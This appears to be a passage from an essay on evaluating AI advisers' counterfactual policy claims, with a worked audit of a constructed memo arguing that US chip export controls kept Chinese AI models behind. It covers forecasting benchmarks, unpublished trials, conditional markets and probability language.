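A more important objection for counterfactual advice is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters usually see the current market price. An adviser judging a rejected policy has no such price to start from. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models,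 which have none of the tools that the best systems use, scored 51.5 on a scale where answering 50 per cent every time earns 50.

### Why a good forecaster may judge counterfactuals badly

A forecaster can be right without understanding causes. If a city orders extra road salt whenever it expects a hard winter, large orders predict more accidents, and a forecaster who watches the orders will score well. But the forecaster would be wrong to advise the city to cancel an order to prevent accidents.

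Good forecasters also rely on the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for ordinary questions, but a counterfactual starts by departing from the status quo. The experts who worked with Liptay and colleagues found that the Opus agent sometimes made the error of relying on past frequencies even though something had disrupted the process that produced them.

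Of the four teams in FOCUS, the winner was made up of people chosen for their forecasts of real events, which is the best evidence that the skill carries over. The psychologist Don Moore, who was not involved in FOCUS, told Quartz he was sceptical that lessons from one setting would apply in others. For AI models the evidence is thin. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between accuracy on the vaccine questions and accuracy on ForecastBench among 17 models, but the margin of error runs from −0.14 to 0.88.

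An adviser's faults may carry over from simulations to real work more reliably than its skill. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time. In forecasts made 150 turns ahead in the game Freeciv, they exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56 per cent of the time. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead on historical measles records from American states, the figure was 82 per cent. A reviewer who finds that an adviser has a fault in a simulation should therefore look for the same fault in its real work, even if success in that simulation proves little.

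### Trials that nobody has published

Randomised trials measure the effects of interventions. If a model finished training before a trial's results came out, a reviewer can ask it to predict the effect and compare its prediction with the result. The reviewer can use natural experiments in the same way, such as a grant with a cut-off or a school that admits pupils by lottery.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on a wide range of field experiments and separately checked those from 2024, which the model was less likely to have seen in training. For 18 per cent of the conclusions, the model was wrong nearly every time. An average score can hide a group of questions that an adviser nearly always gets wrong, so the reviewer should look at what the failures have in common.

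A model may have seen a study's results before they were published, because authors circulate drafts and give talks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), the researchers could not rule out that GPT-4o-mini had seen the data from their first case in training. They had no such worry about their third case, because its data were private. A ministry often has finished trials whose results have not yet been reported, and these make the best questions. Some of them test programmes that had no effect. Journals may never publish such results, and models are poor at predicting them.

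The reviewer should put the same questions to human experts, because a model that does badly may still do better than they do. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked PhD students, faculty and policy practitioners to forecast the results of a field trial, and the forecasts were poor.

### Markets that bet on decisions

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if a government takes a certain decision, and get their money back if the government doesn't take it. The prices estimate P(Y | X), how often outcome Y follows when the government chooses option X. Comparing the prices of two such markets, one for each option, may not tell an adviser how the choice itself would change the outcome, because the government's reasons for choosing an option can also be linked to the outcome.

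Suppose a regulator must decide whether to rescue a failing bank. It can see how deep the trouble is, but the traders can't.

| | Regulator rescues | Recession if rescued | Recession if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep trouble (50 cases) | 45 of 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Shallow trouble (50 cases) | 5 of 50 | 10% | 20% |

A rescue lowers the risk of recession in both rows. Yet recession follows 27.5 of the 50 rescues (55 per cent) and only 13 of the 50 refusals (26 per cent). Well-informed traders would set prices to match those percentages, so a rescue would seem to double the risk. In fact, the risk would be 35 per cent if the regulator rescued every bank and 50 per cent if it rescued none.

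Random assignment corrects the prices. The regulator announces that a lottery will settle one decision in twenty, and the market pays out only on those decisions. How much trouble the bank is in then has no influence on which option it gets, so the prices should move towards 35 and 50 per cent. But the market refunds at least 95 per cent of bets, which gives traders less reason to do research, and no government would decide by lottery whether to rescue a large bank. The method suits frequent, small decisions, such as which firms to inspect or which applicants near the threshold get a grant. For any other conditional market, the reviewer should ask what the decision-maker knew that the traders did not.

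### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions whose answers will never be known and that no trial can approximate. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each person earns a reward for predicting the other group's median answer. Suppose the question is how many jobs a region would have lost without a subsidy. Forecasters can't talk to the other group, so their best strategy is to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which usually means trying to find the right answer.

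The researchers first tried the method on questions whose answers later became known. People rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcome. In a second study, forecasters used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody could check the estimates for policies that governments rejected against actual outcomes.

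Reciprocal scoring fails when both groups make the same mistake. Two panels of American experts in 1965 would probably have earned full marks for the mistaken belief about Kennedy's resolve. The method also penalizes forecasters for using information the other group lacks. If one forecaster finds a document that cuts the estimate from 4,000 jobs to 1,000, but the other group hasn't seen it, the best-scoring answer is still 4,000. Two copies of one AI model would predict each other very well, but that wouldn't prove their estimates were accurate. A reviewer should draw the groups from people with different sources, let both see all the documents, and mix in some questions with known answers.

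### Build a test close to the advice

A ministry choosing between two AI advisers on employment policy should test them on claims like those its decisions depend on, over the same number of years and with the same sort of evidence.

| Advice | Closest questions with answers | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated policy, such as a hiring subsidy | Unpublished trials, lotteries and cut-offs | Reactions that start only when the policy is national |
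| A single decision in a crisis | Past decisions by similar governments, and altered games | Whether the adviser can judge a real history that changed |
| A strategy for the next twenty years | Forecasts of its first steps, and long simulations | Most of the twenty years |

Both advisers should answer the same questions, because a low Brier score on easy questions means little. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues handled this in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* by comparing each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question. The reviewer should also include a simple baseline, such as predicting "no effect" every time or the average effect of earlier programmes, because an adviser that can't beat it adds nothing.

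The number of questions depends on how far apart the advisers are. Let d be the true difference between their average Brier scores, and s the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, the reviewer needs about (2.8 × s ÷ d)² questions. In Bench to the Future 2, the margin of error for the gap between the Claude and Gemini agents implies that s was about 0.18. With that value, the numbers are:

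| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 100 |
| 0.02 | About 640 |
| 0.01 | About 2,500 |

Fewer questions are needed if the two advisers usually give similar answers. FutureSearch reports a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 questions for one pair of systems, which implies that s was only about 0.065. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would then take about 330 questions.

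These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they seldom are. If the reviewer asks ten questions about each programme and an adviser's errors on the same programme have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. A test of 640 questions then gives about as much information as 170 independent ones. The same problem affects the June version of ForecastBench-Sim, whose 4,655 questions came from only eleven games. Adding ten programmes therefore improves the test more than adding ten questions about a programme it already covers.

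Few ministries have hundreds of unpublished trials. With 40 independent questions and s at 0.18, the reviewer can reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. That won't tell two good advisers apart, but it may reveal one that does much worse than the simple rival. The ministry should keep the questions private and choose the pass mark before seeing any answers. If staff use the results to improve their prompts, they need a second, unused set of questions for the final score.

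## A complete audit of one piece of advice

The following memo is constructed. It resembles the advice a model might write for a congressional committee in December 2026:

> In October 2022 the United States stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Without these controls, Chinese laboratories would have had far more computing power, and their models would by now match the best American ones. No reaction by either side would have changed that. Tighter controls would work as the first ones did, so Congress should adopt them.

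### State the claims

"Without these controls" could mean two things. Washington might have skipped the October 2022 rules and written similar ones a year later, or it might have left chip sales to China open until today. The first scenario is quite likely, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the rules and might have prompted Washington to act if it hadn't already. But the memo's claim is about the effect of four years of controls, so it requires the second meaning. The antecedent is therefore that the United States imposed no country-wide controls on AI chips, or on the machines that make them, between October 2022 and December 2026. Earlier bans on particular companies, such as Huawei, stay in place.

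The reviewer needs to define "match" with a number. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the lag was 93 days. The reviewer might count a lag of 30 days or less as a match. A closed Chinese model could have a shorter lag than Kimi, and the American companies may have better models that they have not released.

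| Claim | Baseline | Standard to apply first | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. China would have had more computing power | Open chip sales since October 2022 | Formal | Usable with care: other countries' chip purchases |
| 2. That power would have closed the gap | The same laboratories with the chips they actually had | Both | Partial: laboratories elsewhere with plenty of chips |
| 3. No reaction would have offset the change | Open sales, with everyone free to respond | Historians' criteria | None |
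| 4. Tightening now would work as the first controls did | The rules in force in December 2026 | A causal model, then questions about reactions | None yet, though a November 2026 rule may supply one |

The recommendation depends most on claim 4, so a reviewer with only an hour should start with it. Tighter controls might slow Chinese laboratories in 2027 even if the first three claims are false, but if claim 4 is false, there is no reason to tighten controls.

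### More computing power

Estimates of China's computing power differ because they count different things. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3 per cent of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's.

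The smuggling supports claim 1, since few buyers would pay a smuggler for chips they could order from Nvidia. Legal buyers also got weaker chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia delivered about a million processors to China in 2024, most of which it had slowed down to stay under the American limits.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. If sales had been open and China had a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the leading chip designers, it would have 4 million. That is 1.2 million more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of what China actually has, but still within ChinaTalk's range. The controls may also have made the actual figure harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners a reason for secrecy, and its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI supercomputer performance.

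An analyst could estimate the baseline by difference-in-differences, comparing China's chip purchases with those of other Asian countries before and after October 2022. But some of the chips sold to those countries went on to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Counting those chips as Malaysian would overstate the other countries' purchases and understate China's, making the controls look more effective than they were.

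The baseline must also account for China's own chip industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers have delivered 1.65 million AI processors and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 per cent, as Beijing pushes data centres towards domestic chips. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the controls made China redouble its investment in chipmaking. With open sales, China would therefore probably have made fewer chips of its own. The reduction would have been small at first, because Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024. Open sales would still very likely have given China more computing power, and 90 per cent is a reasonable illustrative probability.

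### Whether chips would have closed the gap

The lag depends heavily on how it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its files on 4 November, but only 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already use it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on.

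The gap in hacking ability was much wider, at least in July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the previous Kimi model scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The figures come from a joint British and American government study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

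A small gap makes claim 2 easier to believe, because a modest number of extra chips might have closed it. It also means the controls achieved less. An adviser can't use the three-month gap to argue that China nearly caught up and then use the ten-month gap to argue that the controls were worth having.

Moonshot itself seems to think chips matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is good evidence that losing chips would slow a laboratory, but weaker evidence that extra chips would have let Moonshot catch up, because a project that needs a certain number of chips to run may not go much faster with more.

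Amazon provides a partial comparison from outside China. It faces no export controls and is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet Raschka finds that its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Having plenty of chips was evidently not enough for Amazon, though it may have given its best ones to paying customers or to other models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so part of their lead may not appear in the benchmarks.

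None of this evidence measures how many days of lag a given number of chips would remove. An illustrative figure of 40 per cent allows for the evidence from Moonshot but gives more weight to Amazon and to Lambert's observation.

### What else would have changed

In the memo, Chinese laboratories keep everything they have learned since 2022 and also receive more chips. This may fail the cotenability test, because they learned some of it by coping with a shortage of chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution argument that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. A recent example is GLM-5.4, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Z.AI says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

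*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. It counts how often developers copied open language-model projects to build on them, before and after major American policy events. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of 0.131. The difference was largest after controls on computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

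Jin and colleagues describe these as associations, and other events in the same weeks, such as a popular Chinese release, could have produced some of the difference. They also measured activity rather than model quality. Chinese laboratories with plenty of chips would still have wanted cheaper training, so the controls caused only part of the efficiency gain.

American companies could have reacted too. With a Chinese rival closer behind, they might have spent more or released models sooner. But if Nvidia couldn't have made more chips, every chip it sold to China would have left one fewer for American laboratories, which would have helped China catch up. The memo mentions none of these reactions. If the extra chips would have closed the gap without them, the chance that China would still have caught up with them might be, for illustration, 60 per cent.

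### Whether tightening would work now

Congress would be tightening the rules in force in December 2026, which are much stricter on rented computing power than those of a month earlier. A rule from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments.

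The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

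The average lag shows how much such a rule might achieve. After a model's release, its lag grows by a day every day until the laboratory releases a better one. If Moonshot released a major model every six months, each two months behind at launch, its average lag would be 2 + 6 ÷ 2 = 5 months. With a release every twelve months, it would be 2 + 12 ÷ 2 = 8 months. If the rule caused that slowdown, it would have added three months to the average lag, provided that each new model still launched only two months behind and no other Chinese laboratory filled the gap. An adviser must credit those months to the November rule, not to whatever Congress does next.

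The memo doesn't specify what Congress should tighten. Congress could stop sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, which American licensing reopened in January 2026, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. It could also pay for more inspectors to catch smugglers, or restrict the memory that AI chips need. The evidence for restricting memory is fairly strong. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

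"As the first ones did" is the weakest phrase in the memo. Nobody has measured how the first controls affected the gap, so there is no known effect to extrapolate from. Circumstances have also changed, because Chinese laboratories now have more domestic chips to fall back on and more established smuggling routes than they did in 2022. A narrower claim worth testing is that a named measure would lengthen the average Chinese lag by at least a month during 2027, compared with the November rule alone. The chance of that might be anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, depending on the measure.

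The memo's omissions also favor one conclusion. Leaving out the H200 sales makes the controls look steadier than they were, and leaving out the November rule makes further action look more urgent.

### Multiply the chain

The first three claims form a chain leading to the memo's main conclusion, that Chinese models would by now match American ones. All the percentages are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

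| Case | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90% | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| Claim 1 almost certain | 99% | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Claim 2 stronger | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Claim 2 weaker | 90% | 20% | 60% | 11% |
| Claim 3 stronger | 90% | 40% | 80% | 29% |

Better evidence on chip purchases would hardly change the result, but evidence on how much chips help a laboratory could halve it or raise it by half. China might also have caught up by some other route. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it catches up even if a step in the chain fails, the total probability is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.10, or about 30 per cent.

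The result also depends on what "without these controls" means. Suppose it removes only the October 2022 rules, and there was a 70 per cent chance that Washington would soon have imposed similar ones and kept China behind. The chain's 22 per cent then falls to 0.22 × 0.30, or less than 7 per cent.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, sets out how American intelligence agencies should put such numbers into words. ODNI is the office that oversees those agencies. Analysts may use these terms:

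| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A match is therefore "unlikely", but lowering claim 2 from just 40 to 35 per cent would reduce the probability of the whole chain to 19 per cent, which is "very unlikely". A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief complains that the bands draw overly fine distinctions and that few assessments use them. The reviewer can avoid this problem by giving the range next to the word.

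Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and it is separate from likelihood. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the finding needs two sentences: "It is unlikely (about 20 to 30 per cent) that Chinese models would have matched American ones by December 2026 without the controls. Confidence in this judgement is low because nobody has measured how far extra chips would have narrowed the gap."

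The explanation after "because" matters more than the confidence label. National Intelligence University (2024) points out that ICD 203 never defined confidence levels, so agencies use different criteria. It also describes a nonsensical pairing, in which analysts say one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence.

### The best rival account

In the strongest rival account, Chinese laboratories would have had more chips but would still be a few months behind, because they follow and learn from American models. One way to do this is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Nobody can distil a model before it exists, so a laboratory that relies on distillation will stay behind no matter how many chips it has.

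The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Z.AI's experience also fits this account. One of The Business Times' sources said American safeguards against distillation are part of the reason the company's next large model is late. American open-weight models have also trailed by similar periods, according to Raschka's figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

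Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against the rival explanation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences, and that Moonshot attributes the previous version's strength to its own designs. The improvement is harder to dismiss than the attribution, which a company accused of copying would make whether or not it was true.

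The two accounts imply different outcomes for 2027. If chips determine how fast Chinese laboratories progress, those that rent a lot of computing power overseas should fall behind those that rent little, starting around the February licence deadline. If distillation determines it, the laboratories that relied on distillation most should slow down, whether or not they lose their overseas chips. Both pressures are growing at once, so comparing laboratories is a better test than watching the overall gap. Comparing laboratories that received H200s in 2026 with those that did not would also be useful, although the government may have favoured the strongest laboratories.

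One result will not settle whether the memo's conclusion is right. Suppose the laboratories that rent the most do fall behind, and the reviewer thinks this is twice as likely if the conclusion is right as if it is wrong. The odds would go from 22 to 78 to 44 to 78, raising the probability from 22 to 36 per cent, so the conclusion would still be "unlikely".

### How much checking the decision deserves

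ODNI tells agencies to adapt its standards to each product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, but it doesn't say how much effort to spend. A rough upper limit on spending for checks is the cost of a wrong decision multiplied by the chance that checking would prevent it. If a senator wants one sentence for a speech, an error might cost $20,000 in staff time and embarrassment. With a 5 per cent chance of preventing it, checking is worth at most $1,000. If Congress is considering a law that could cost $2 billion in lost sales and retaliation, the same 5 per cent chance makes checking worth up to $100 million. These figures are invented, but the two limits would still differ greatly even if the figures were badly wrong.

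A few hours of auditing are enough for the speech. A staff member splits the memo into its claims, looks up the latest gap, notices that "match" is undefined, and keeps only the claim about computing power.

For the law, the committee should first make the adviser name the measure. It can then ask a specialist in chip supply and someone who has trained large models to estimate claims 2 and 4 separately. An economist can compare chip purchases, with placebo tests, but given the table of probabilities, the committee should probably spend little on this. If a model wrote the memo, a reviewer should also question the model again with the client's wishes reversed, bring in a critic, and score the model on earlier export rules whose effects on chip sales it could not have seen in training.

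The committee could also check by waiting. By the summer of 2027 it could see how operators responded to the February deadline and whether Moonshot's next release was late, which desk research can't reveal now. Waiting has a drawback if Chinese companies use those months to stockpile chips, so it makes more sense for a ban on rented computing power, which the November rule already covers, than for a restriction on memory, which a buyer can store in a warehouse.

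### The audit record

The record uses three verdicts. A claim is supported if the evidence favours it over the best rival and it still holds under reasonable changes to its weakest assumption. It is open if the evidence fits both about equally well, or if the deciding evidence is still missing. It is unsupported, though it may still be true, if the draft depends on something nobody has shown or if the evidence favours the rival.

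| Claim as tested | Main evidence | Weakest assumption | Probability | Effect on the recommendation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With open sales, China would have had more AI computing power by December 2026 | Falling share of world computing power; large-scale smuggling; slowed-down chips | Beijing would have let companies buy freely | 80–95% | Small: necessary for the memo's story, but not enough to justify tightening | Supported |
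| 2. That power would have cut the lag to 30 days or less | For: Moonshot's expected delays. Against: Amazon's lag; Lambert's observation | Chips, rather than distillation or skill, set the pace | 20–60% | Large: decides how much the controls achieved | Open |
| 3. No reaction would have kept China behind | Shift towards efficiency after the controls, of unknown size | Laboratories would have become as efficient without a shortage | 40–80% | Moderate | Open |
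| Claims 1 to 3 together: a match by December 2026 | As above | Claim 2 | 6–46% | Moderate: the memo's main argument, but tightening could work without it | Unsupported |
| 4. Tightening now would work as the first controls did | No measured effect of the first controls | New controls would meet the same China as in 2022 | None for this wording; 30–60% for a named measure adding a month | Decisive | Unsupported as written; the narrower version is open |

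The combined range for the first three claims runs from the product of their low figures to the product of their high figures. It is wider than a reviewer would normally need, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The committee should send the memo back. The evidence supports this version: "The export controls have very likely reduced China's computing power. Even without them, Chinese models would be unlikely to match American ones today, though the evidence is thin. A new rule on overseas data centres took effect in November and could slow Chinese laboratories in 2027. Before tightening the controls further, Congress should choose a specific measure and ask what it would add to that rule."
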